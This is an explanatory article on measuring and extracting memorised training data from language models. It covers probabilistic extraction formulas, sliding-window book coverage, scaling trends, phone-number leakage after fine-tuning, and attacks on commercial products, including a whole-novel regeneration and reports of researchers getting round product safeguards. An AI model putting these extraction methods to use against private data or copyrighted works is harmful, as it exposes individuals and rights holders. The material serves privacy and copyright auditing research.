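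Failing the test doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised a text. All 5,000 Wikipedia candidates were in OLMo 2's training data, yet about 97% of the 50-token endings fell short of the threshold at the 0.1% target. The model has probably not memorised most of those, but it may have memorised others that only a longer opening, a different prompt or another score would reveal. For example, some GPT-2 passages reappeared only when Carlini and colleagues supplied everything the model had written before them. The test limits false claims of memorisation but not missed cases, so a developer can't use a failed test to show that a model never trained on a book.

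## How many attempts it takes, and the case of whole books

In the Wikipedia test, a 50-token ending counted as memorised if the model gave it a probability above about 1 in 110,000. At that probability, prompting the model once with the passage's opening would almost certainly produce a different ending, but doing so half a million times would very probably produce the memorised one at least once. Whether memorised text comes out therefore depends on the number of attempts, and the most common test uses only one.

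### What a single greedy attempt misses

The standard test counts exact 50-token copies under greedy decoding, and Google and Meta report extraction rates of this kind when they release models. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how the test can fail on a passage from the training data of Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the ending but missed the 37th, which the model ranked second, so the test records the passage as safe. Every later token ranked first, and sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step reproduces the whole ending in 16.2% of attempts.

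The test can also overstate how often users would see a passage. Suppose the model gives every token of a 50-token ending a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding reproduces the ending every time, while sampling reproduces it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Most users receive sampled text, so they would rarely see the ending.

### Computing the chance without sampling

One way to measure the chance of a copy is to run the model thousands of times and count. Hayes and colleagues get the same number from a single pass. They feed the model the opening together with the true ending and read off the probability of each true token given the text before it. They then apply the sampler's own rule, which discards all but the 40 most probable tokens and rescales the rest to add up to one, and multiply the results:

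$$p=\prod_{i=1}^{50}\Pr\nolimits_{40}(s_i\mid \text{opening},s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

An ending's generation probability would follow directly from its log-perplexity if the sampler used all tokens. But the sampler chooses only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so an ending that contains even one token outside the top 40 has a probability of exactly zero.

One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

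$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To reach a chance *c* of at least one success, an attacker needs

$$n\geq\frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. With *p* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.95, the numerator is −2.996 and the denominator −0.0010005, which gives 2,995 attempts. When *p* is small, the answer for a 95% chance is always close to 3/*p*. A thousand attempts, which would produce the ending once on average, give only a 63% chance of seeing it.

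| Probability per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 17 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 69,000 | about 300,000 |

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by sampling 1,000 endings for each from Pythia 6.9B, and the observed frequencies agreed with the calculated ones. They propose reporting extraction with the number of attempts and the chance of success. The tester chooses both numbers, since a risk that is acceptable for a stock phrase may be unacceptable for a phone number.

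The calculation requires the true ending, so a developer or researcher can do it but an attacker can't. It also ignores the difficulty of recognising the right answer among thousands of outputs. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can often check a card or phone number by other means. There may be no such check for a paragraph of prose.

### How far the greedy rate is off

Hayes and colleagues compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling on 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of the Pythia models. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages, while the share extractable by sampling rose with the number of attempts to a maximum of 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

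The maximum is a poor estimate of how much memorisation the greedy test misses, because with unlimited attempts the sampler will eventually produce every ending it can, including endings that are predictable but not memorised. When Cooper and colleagues ran OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia with the same 40-token rule, 10.4% of the endings from unseen entries had a probability above zero.

The comparison is more convincing at a fixed number of attempts. With 500,000 attempts per passage, 4.4% of the Enron passages had at least a 90% chance of being generated, more than three times the greedy rate. The share was 0.3% among 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam-filtering collection, used as unseen text. These emails are only a loose match for company correspondence, but a closer match would probably still show a large gap.

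With few attempts, sampling extracts less than greedy decoding. Sampling from the 2.8-billion-parameter model needs about 17 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate if a passage must have a 50% chance of appearing, and about 169 if it must have a 99.9% chance. A person who asks once will therefore see less than the greedy rate suggests, while a persistent attacker can get more.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but when the researchers counted repeated attempts, GPT-Neo leaked more at every number they tried.

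### Copies that differ by a few tokens

An exact-match test rejects a copy that differs from the original by one space. To count such copies, Cooper and colleagues measure edit distance, the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They count an ending as near-verbatim if it is within five edits of the true 50 tokens. The near-verbatim probability of the true ending is the sum of the probabilities of all endings within that distance.

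For example, when Llama 1 13B is prompted with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, it produces the exact ending with a probability of 14.3%. The ending from greedy decoding is slightly different and has a probability of 14.8%, and a third version has 6.7%. A reader would regard any of the three as a copy, and together they appear in about 36% of attempts.

Adding up the probabilities of every acceptable version is impossible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing at most two of the 50 tokens alone gives more than a trillion versions. Sampling avoids this enumeration but is slow, because reliably estimating a probability near 1 in 1,000 takes about 100,000 samples for each passage.

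Cooper and colleagues replace the sampling with a constrained beam search. At each step, the program keeps the 20 most likely partial endings and extends each with the 40 tokens that the sampler would allow, using the sampler's rescaled probabilities. At the last step it keeps all 800 resulting endings, and the tester adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true one. This takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. The sum may be too low, because other near-copies may lie outside the 800, but it can't be too high. For the *Gatsby* passage, the sum was 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact ending.

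A beam of 20 is certain to keep any ending with a probability above 1 in 21, but the search usually finds endings far less likely than that. To have a probability of at least 0.001, a 50-token ending must average about 0.87 per token and can depart from the model's first choice at most nine times. Beam search concentrates on such endings. In one case that Cooper and colleagues checked against 10,000 samples, it recovered 89% of the sampled estimate.

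They applied the method to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a different selection from the one in the matched comparison. The second column shows the share of passages whose probability is at least 0.1%:

| What counts as a copy | Greedy decoding | Probability of at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens exact | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

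The rates stayed near zero for 5,000 passages written after the training data ended, so most of the gain over the usual test comes from real memorisation. The total is still under 3%.

The difference was much larger for a book the model had memorised well. In Llama 2 70B, allowing five edits made 1,606 more *Gatsby* sequences extractable at the 0.1% threshold, and 1,289 of these had an exact-copy probability of zero. Their average near-verbatim probability was 8.6%. Some of the edits are trivial. One copy has an extra space after a dash and a probability of 77.7%, but a test that required exact matches would have counted that passage as not extractable.

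### Scanning a whole book

The rates so far are averages over passages from many documents, so they are a poor guide to any particular one. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation book by book. It tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models.

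The researchers move a 100-token window along the text of the book, 10 characters at a time. At each position, they treat the first 50 tokens as the opening and the last 50 as the ending, and compute the probability that the model generates the ending from the opening. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, yields about 27,000 windows. The windows overlap heavily because nobody outside the company knows where the training software cut the book into blocks, and a passage that looks safe from one starting point may be extractable from another.

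The result is a figure called coverage. For a chosen probability τ, it is

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\text{characters inside at least one ending with } p\geq\tau}{\text{characters in the book}}$$

They tested their lowest τ, 0.1%, on books the models could not have memorised. In a novel from 2025, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely ending under Llama 3.1 70B had a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, passed the threshold in only four small areas of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably seen elsewhere.

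### From almost nothing to almost everything

On randomly chosen passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6%. The same model has memorised George Orwell's *1984* almost completely, and the passage endings it writes at least once in four attempts cover more than half of the book. These results are consistent because a model that stored 1,000 of the 200,000 books in full and nothing of the others would also have a rate of about 0.5%.

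The contrast between books is just as sharp when Cooper and colleagues compare *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data. The table gives coverage at three thresholds:

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
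| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data does not determine how much of it a model stores. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B is about 96%.

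Most of the 200 books resemble *Sandman Slim*, with less than 2% coverage in both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, although many others exceeded 10%. The selection does not represent Books3 as a whole, because Cooper and colleagues drew 100 titles at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including popular books and works by the authors suing Meta. Popularity does not fully explain the results, because similar models differ widely on the same popular book. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, one of the random titles, was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but only 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B, two Chinese models of similar size. Their developers have not disclosed whether they used Books3.

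Some books fall in between, and their results depend heavily on the length of the opening. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B had about 12.5% coverage with a 50-token opening and nearly 80% with an 800-token one. The seven largest models in the study had all memorised the same two areas of the novel, which contain passages widely quoted online. A match in a famous passage is therefore weak evidence that a developer trained on the book itself.

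### Generating a book from its first words

Even when coverage is high, someone using the method to copy a book would need about half of the book to begin with, because the method supplies 50 tokens of the true text before every ending.

Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B in one continuous run. They gave the model only the first few words of the first chapter and used a beam search that kept eight candidates. The program added 50 tokens at a time and dropped the oldest text once the context reached 3,000 tokens, so every later prompt consisted of what the program had already produced. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program inserted the next chapter heading each time. The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a word-by-word comparison in which 1 is a perfect match. The differences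 were mainly in formatting, with an occasional skipped line.

Beam search has no randomness, so this extraction takes one attempt and the attempts formula does not apply. But the researchers tried a handful of settings and openings before the extraction worked, and they describe the result as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested. It shows that ordinary software can extract a whole novel from a publicly released model. Other researchers have since recovered near-verbatim text from books in commercial products.

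### A census against later books by the same author

The 0.1% threshold was deliberately strict, so the coverage figures understate how much the models have memorised. In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues replaced it with a matched comparison. They applied the sliding window with Llama 3.1 70B to four pairs of books, each made up of a book in the training data and one the same author published after the training data ended. The later book shows how high unseen text can score.

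The threshold for each pair is the highest probability of any window in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten. A single famous quotation could push it far too high, so the researchers first removed passages that the later book had borrowed from older texts. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They used an AI model to help find the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person verified each passage before removing it.

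| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Coverage at the threshold | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* (Dan Brown) | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* (Suzanne Collins) | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* (Ta-Nehisi Coates) | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
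| *Killer Instinct* (Joseph Finder) | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | effectively none | effectively none |

Only one window in *Killer Instinct* scored above the threshold, and the rest of the book scored almost the same as Finder's later novel. This comparison is also a check on the method, since if older books scored higher simply because the model knew more about their period, *Killer Instinct*, published in 2006, should have scored higher too.

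The census has weaknesses that the test on Wikipedia passages did not. It compares each book with only one other book, gives no false-positive rate, and sets the threshold from the single highest-scoring window. A later book that was slightly harder to predict throughout could lower the threshold by a factor of 100,000, because over 50 tokens that is only about a third of a bit of surprise per token. But most of the coverage would remain after a correction of that size, as the last column shows.

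### Memorised text that no one could extract

Probabilities this small are evidence of memorisation because unseen text scores even lower, but they are useless to an attacker. To have a 95% chance of producing an ending with a probability of 10⁻²¹, they would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues then asked how much of *The Da Vinci Code* someone could obtain with an illustrative budget of 100,000 attempts per window. An ending needs a probability of about 1 in 33,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing in that many attempts. Exact endings that meet this condition cover 12.3% of the book, and allowing up to five edits raises the figure to 18.7%. More than half of the book is therefore memorised by the census standard but could not be reliably extracted as exact copies on this budget.

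They propose to keep the term "extractable memorisation" for text that meets two conditions:

1. Its score is above the threshold set by a matched comparison, so there is evidence that the model memorised it.
2. A fixed procedure will produce it within a stated number of attempts with a stated probability, such as 95% within 100,000.

If Lemley and Cooper are right about American law, a model will count as containing a copy of a book only when the book is easy to extract, so the difference between memorised and extractable text matters to courts.

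The number of attempts depends partly on whether they are counted for one person or across all users. One person would have to repeat a prompt about 3,000 times to be fairly sure of seeing an ending with a probability of 0.1%. But if a million people each entered the same prompt once, about a thousand of them would receive that ending without trying to extract anything.

The second condition also allows methods other than sampling, and the choice of method changes the result. When Cooper and colleagues ran their beam search on the windows of *The Da Vinci Code*, the 800 endings it returned for each window included exact copies covering 10.4% of the book and near-copies covering 17.1%. This is almost as much as 100,000 samples would yield, and the search took only about as much computation as 20 samples. Some of those endings, covering 1.8% of the book exactly and 2.3% with edits, were so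 unlikely that 100,000 samples would probably have missed them.

An attacker without the book could not tell which of the 800 endings was real and would have to choose the most likely one. Taking only that ending for each window recovered exact copies covering 6.1% of the book and near-copies covering 13.6%. Even these figures assume that the attacker already has the 50 tokens before each ending.

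## What makes more training data come out

Llama 3.1 70B was trained on both *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, but it memorised nearly all of the first and almost none of the second. How often a text occurs in the training data partly explains such differences. Model size, the length of the opening the attacker supplies, the kind of text and any later fine-tuning also affect how much comes out.

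### Links repeated on a single web page

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues ran an early test of how repetition and model size affect extraction, using one web page from GPT-2's training data. The page, on the text-sharing site Pastebin, listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. Each link contained a random six-character code followed by the discussion's title, so a model that had never seen the link would be very unlikely to guess it. OpenAI confirmed that the researchers' counts of how often the links appeared were within 5% of the true numbers.

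They gave three sizes of GPT-2 the text that comes before the code, sampled 10,000 continuations from each model and looked for exact copies of the links. If a link didn't turn up, they made the task easier by supplying the code as well and using a search similar to beam search. The paper lists 13 links, which occur between 8 and 359 times:

| GPT-2 model | Parameters | Links found by sampling | Links found in total, with the easier task |
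|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 1.5 billion | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | 345 million | 4 | 8 |
| Small | 117 million | 0 | 1 |

The largest model produced every link that occurred 33 times or more and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. GPT-2 passed over its data about twelve times, so 33 occurrences on the page amount to nearly 400 exposures during training. The smallest model produced only the link that occurred 359 times, and only when the code was supplied.

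The number of occurrences did not alone determine whether a model produced a link. The medium model failed to produce a link that occurred 72 times, even on the easier task, but sampling from it produced links that occurred 64 and 56 times. A miss also doesn't prove that the model hadn't stored the link. With 10,000 samples, a link needs a probability of about 1 in 3,300 per sample to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

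### Three log-linear trends

Thirteen links are enough to show an effect but too few to show its shape. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, using hundreds of thousands of passages from the Pile. They tested four models of the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and counted an attempt as successful only if greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

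A random sample of the Pile contains too few heavily repeated passages to reveal a trend. The study therefore drew 1,000 passages from each of many ranges of repetition, such as 6 to 8 occurrences and 724 to 861 occurrences. It did this separately for each passage length, up to 500 tokens.

On this weighted sample, the share of passages extracted rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the model's size:

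$$\text{share extracted (\%)}\approx a+19\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

Here *a* is a constant. A tenfold increase in size adds 19 percentage points, and a doubling adds about 6. The line must eventually flatten, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

A larger model also predicts unseen text better, which could produce the same trend without memorisation. To check for this, Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave the same openings to the GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, and larger GPT-2 models did not complete more. The GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

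Repetition had the same kind of effect. Between 2 and 900 occurrences, each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of passages the models reproduced. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times. They also failed on some that occurred thousands of times, often because their output differed from the original by an unimportant character.

The third trend is that longer prompts extract more training data. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of the true text and 65% when given 450. A test with short prompts therefore misses much of what a model has stored. However, few attackers will have 450 tokens of a document and still need the next 50.

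When Carlini, Lee and colleagues drew passages at random, the trends for model size and prompt length held, but the rates were far lower. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token passage, the largest model reproduced the last 50 for 7% of passages, the smallest for 4%, and GPT-2 XL for 2%. The researchers estimate that an attacker with the right prompts could extract at least 1% of the Pile from the largest model but not from GPT-2 XL.

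### Where the trends hold and where they break

Carlini, Lee and colleagues repeated the measurements on other model families. Larger models reproduced more text in every family, but rates varied so widely between families that size alone does not predict how much a model from a different family will leak. OPT, a family of models from Meta, was trained on a deduplicated collection that only partly overlapped with the Pile. Its 66-billion-parameter model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile passages than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo did. Without OPT's exact training data, the researchers could not tell whether the lower rate came from careful data preparation or from training on different data.

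The T5 models, which learn to restore missing words in a text, did not follow the trend for repetition. Passages that occurred 138 to 158 times came out more often than those that occurred 159 to 196 times. The first group consisted mainly of blank space, which any model can predict. T5 also memorised far less than GPT-Neo. A 3-billion-parameter T5 model restored 3.5% of the passages that occurred 100 times, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size completed 53.6%, though the two tasks differ.

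Later studies mostly confirm that, within a model family, larger models memorise more. On the extraction challenge, the success rate rose from 19.8% for the smallest GPT-Neo model to 70.6% for the largest. *Shared Path* (2025) tested whether multilingual models reproduced 15-token endings exactly after 135-token openings. The rate was 0.32% for the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT and 1.56% for the 13-billion-parameter version. But in the mT5 family, a multilingual version of T5, the largest model tested memorised less than a smaller one.

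*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares models that read only from left to right with models that learned to fill gaps in text. Both kinds memorised more with 3 billion parameters than with 1 billion. One 32-token book passage that occurred 128 times in the training data had a probability of 71% under a left-to-right model and 59% under its gap-filling counterpart, so heavy repetition made both leak.

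*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that larger models also need fewer exposures to memorise a passage. Extrapolating from models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the paper suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three, but this extends a trend from three points a long way. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B stored very little of most of the books they tested, though only Meta knows how often each book occurred in its training data. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies left a weaker trace in a larger training set.

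*Positional Fragility in LLMs* also reports an exception to the trend that longer prompts extract more text. The two smaller models reproduced the most text after openings of around 50 tokens, and longer openings did not help. The 8-billion-parameter model maintained its rate as the openings grew. An auditor testing a small model should therefore try several lengths, since the longest may not reveal the most.

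How memorisation grows with repetition is also uncertain. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites 2022 research that found memorisation grows superlinearly, so ten times as many copies lead to more than ten times as much memorisation. That research counted how often models produced a text, whereas Carlini, Lee and colleagues counted how many passages a model could complete when given their true openings, so the two findings are compatible. The survey lists as an open question whether repetition has the same effect on code as on prose.

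### Text that compresses well

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used the zlib compressor to discard candidates that were easy to predict. Compressibility might also explain which training texts a model stores, since a compressible text contains less information to learn. Huang, Yang and colleagues tested this on open models with public training data in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (2026).

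They gave each model 100 tokens from its training data, had it write the next 50, and measured the edit distance between its output and the true ending. A distance of 0 is an exact copy, and a distance of 50 means the model got essentially nothing right. To avoid counting text copied from the prompt, they left out passages whose ending overlapped heavily with the opening.

For single passages, the link between compressibility and edit distance was weak. The correlation was about 0.6 (1 is a perfect straight line) across 240,000 passages with OLMo 1B. Huang and colleagues say this is because each passage contains little data, and 50 tokens give a very rough picture of how varied a text is.

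They then pooled all passages with the same edit distance, giving 51 groups, and computed the entropy of each group's tokens:

$$\text{entropy}=-\sum_x \hat p(x)\,\log_2 \hat p(x)$$

Here *p̂*(*x*) is the share of the group's tokens that are *x*. A group with two equally common tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with 1,024 has 10 bits. For OLMo 2 7B, the entropy rose from about 4 bits for exact copies to about 11 bits for complete failures, with a correlation of 0.945. The other models had correlations between 0.92 and 0.97. Compressing each group with zlib gave a weak correlation of −0.26, so the result depends on how one measures compressibility.

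The correlation above 0.9 describes 51 averages, which hide the differences between individual passages. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot predict whether a model will reproduce a particular passage. The small number of exact copies may also account for some of the trend. A small group can contain fewer different tokens, which limits its entropy, and the exact copies contained only about a thousand. When the researchers corrected for the number of different tokens in each group, the trend reversed.

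The more serious difficulty is that the same relationship holds for unseen text. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo 2 on about 3,000 samples from LiveBench, a benchmark published after the model's training data ended, and found a correlation of 0.965. The model can't have memorised those samples, so the relationship seems to show mainly that text drawn from a small set of common tokens is easier to continue, whether or not the model has seen it.

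They also tried to use the position of the fitted line to decide whether a whole collection had been in the training data. This worked in eight of ten cases. Both errors were on unseen collections from the same sources as the training data, which is where a membership test is most needed.

Complexity may have opposite effects in small and large models. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) measures how complex a passage is in a model's internal representation. At moderate levels of repetition, sufficiently large models memorised complex passages less often than simple ones, while small models tended to memorise the complex ones. Compressibility is therefore a poor guide to whether any one text is safe from extraction. GPT-2, for example, memorised random strings, which barely compress, because they occurred many times on one page.

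### Fine-tuning on private data

Pretraining covers trillions of tokens, whereas fine-tuning repeats a small collection several times, and that collection is more likely to be private. Al Sahili and colleagues tested how many phone numbers they could extract from a model after fine-tuning. They combined 14,500 ordinary Enron emails with 2,000 messages that contained a phone number. Of those 2,000 messages, 1,000 appeared once in the training set, and 250 appeared at each repetition count from two to five.

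They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. After three passes over the data, they prompted the models with the text before each number and used greedy decoding. They counted only exact copies of the digits as successes.

| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
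|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The small drop for Llama between three and four copies could be due to chance with groups of 250. The rates are far higher than for pretraining, where a passage that occurs once rarely comes out. But the models saw each copy three times here, and a number may also have appeared in other emails, such as in a sender's signature. The Enron emails are public, so the models may have seen some of them before. That earlier exposure probably explains little of the result, because LLaDA-8B, the diffusion model in the infilling study, recovered only 0.3% of the phone numbers before fine-tuning.

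The settings of the fine-tuning matter as well. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on reports of drug side effects. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA trains two matrices whose product has the same shape:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+BA$$

*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* sets how much the model can learn. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Savine found that memorisation grew with rank but levelled off at higher ranks.

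Adapting a transformer's value and output matrices also led to more memorisation. These matrices determine what information passes on, while the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. The fine-tuned model was also better at completing passages to which it assigned a lower perplexity, and a ranking attack relies on this relationship.

Researchers know less about how model size affects memorisation in fine-tuned models. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) notes that work on how exact memorisation scales has focused on pretraining.

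Fine-tuning can also bring out text that a model memorised earlier. *Finetuning Activates Verbatim Recall of Copyrighted Books in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one novelist's books made models reproduce books by more than 30 unrelated authors, while fine-tuning on synthetic text had almost no such effect. The fine-tuning data did not contain those books, so the models must have memorised them during pretraining. Three models from different providers had also memorised the same parts of the same books.

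### Results on deployed products

Companies that sell access to a model usually train it to act as an assistant and add filters around it, so results on open models may not carry over. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. Under earlier attacks, it seemed to leak about 50 times less training data than any other model they had tested. Their new attack made it emit training data 150 times as often as the earlier attacks did. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 examples, which they confirmed with the same search of public data they had used in their GPT-2 test. They estimated that more queries would yield over ten times as much data.

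Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. After publication, the technology news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag requests like those used in the attack as violations of its terms of service. Nasr and colleagues say that the attack worked on no other product they tried.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well. They got round safeguards in some of the products, but didn't need to for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

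Their score is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in order. It counts only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with the cost of the main run:

| Product | Share of the book | Longest near-exact stretch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
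| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of three other books, George Orwell's *1984* and two works in the public domain. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and attempts on one novel from Books3 recovered nothing from any of the four products. As a control, the researchers used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the products could continue its opening.

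Each row of the table gives the run that recovered the most text, with settings that the researchers chose separately for each product, so the table does not rank the companies. The researchers also say that they did not try to find the most text that each model would produce. The low figure for GPT-4.1 may reflect its refusals more than how much it has memorised.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though the researchers do not say their findings were the reason. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, their procedure still worked on some products.

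According to a *Financial Times* report on the study, *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data*, the AI industry argues that training on copyrighted books is fair use because it turns the works into something new. In the two American cases decided by then, both judges noted that the authors had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. Ahmed and colleagues' results provide evidence of such copying, though for different models and mostly different books.

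### Why the percentages cannot be compared directly

The extraction rate for one model can be anything from a fraction of a percent to 70%, depending on the test. These figures all describe GPT-J, the largest model of the GPT-Neo family:

| Test | True text supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated passages over-represented, exact 50-token ending | 50 tokens | 33% of passages |
| The same sample | 450 tokens | 65% of passages |
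| Random passages, exact 50-token ending | 950 tokens | 7% of passages |
| Extraction challenge, best of 20 candidate endings | 50 tokens | 70.6% of passages |
| Free sampling, output copied in stretches of at least 50 tokens | none | 0.22% of generated tokens |

Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured the first three figures, Al Sahili and colleagues the fourth, and Nasr and colleagues the last. Most of the gap between 7% and 70.6% arises because the challenge contains only extractable passages. The last figure is a share of what the model wrote, not of what it trained on.

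The length of the required copy matters as much. OLMo 2 32B completed 10 tokens of a Wikipedia passage ten times as often as it completed 50. *Shared Path* required 15 tokens, so its 1.56% rate for the 13-billion-parameter mGPT doesn't show that mGPT leaks more than a model with a 1% rate on 50-token endings.

The measured extraction rate can double depending on what counts as a match. For passages that occurred 100 times in the training data, Carlini, Lee and colleagues found that 15.8% of a model's outputs matched the true ending, while 32.6% matched some passage in the training data. An opening that occurs in many documents can have several real endings, and the standard test accepts only one. Under the book study's rule, a product that reproduced a novel in scattered 90-word pieces would score 0%.

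Even when one team applies the same rule to every model, the number of attempts can change which model yields more training data. In free sampling, Pythia 1.4B at first produced more distinct pieces of training data than GPT-J, which has four times as many parameters. As Nasr and colleagues generated more text, Pythia began to repeat itself and GPT-J overtook it, so a shorter test would have wrongly suggested that Pythia had more training data to extract.

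## What holds extraction back

Most training text never comes out of a model, even when the developer takes no precautions. The size of the training collection explains much of this. Developers can reduce the risk further by cleaning the data, training differently or limiting what users can see.

### One sequence among trillions of tokens

A passage that occurs once influences a single training step, and later batches partly undo its effect by pulling the parameters in other directions. In a collection of ten trillion tokens, a 100-token passage is one part in 100 billion.

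In the Smart Compose test, Carlini and colleagues measured negligible exposure for canaries that made up about one in a billion training sequences. Wei and colleagues found that their models memorised the same planted texts less when the rest of the collection was larger, and concluded that the risk depends on a text's frequency relative to the whole collection. They advise developers to dilute sensitive data by enlarging the collection, and to place it early in training so that later batches can overwrite it.

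The dilution experiments went only up to 500 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3, and compared models of the same size. A developer who collects more data usually trains a larger model too, and larger models memorise more. A bigger web crawl also contains more copies of a popular novel or a standard licence, so dilution does little to prevent the extraction of text that people copy often.

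Models still reproduce some text that occurs only once in their training data, as Barmina and colleagues found for 6.6% of the Comma model's unprompted outputs. Even a model that could reproduce only one in a million of the 50-token passages in a six-trillion-token collection could reproduce 120,000 of them. Many passages that look unique have near-copies elsewhere in the data, which act as repetitions.

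### Removing duplicates and secrets from the data

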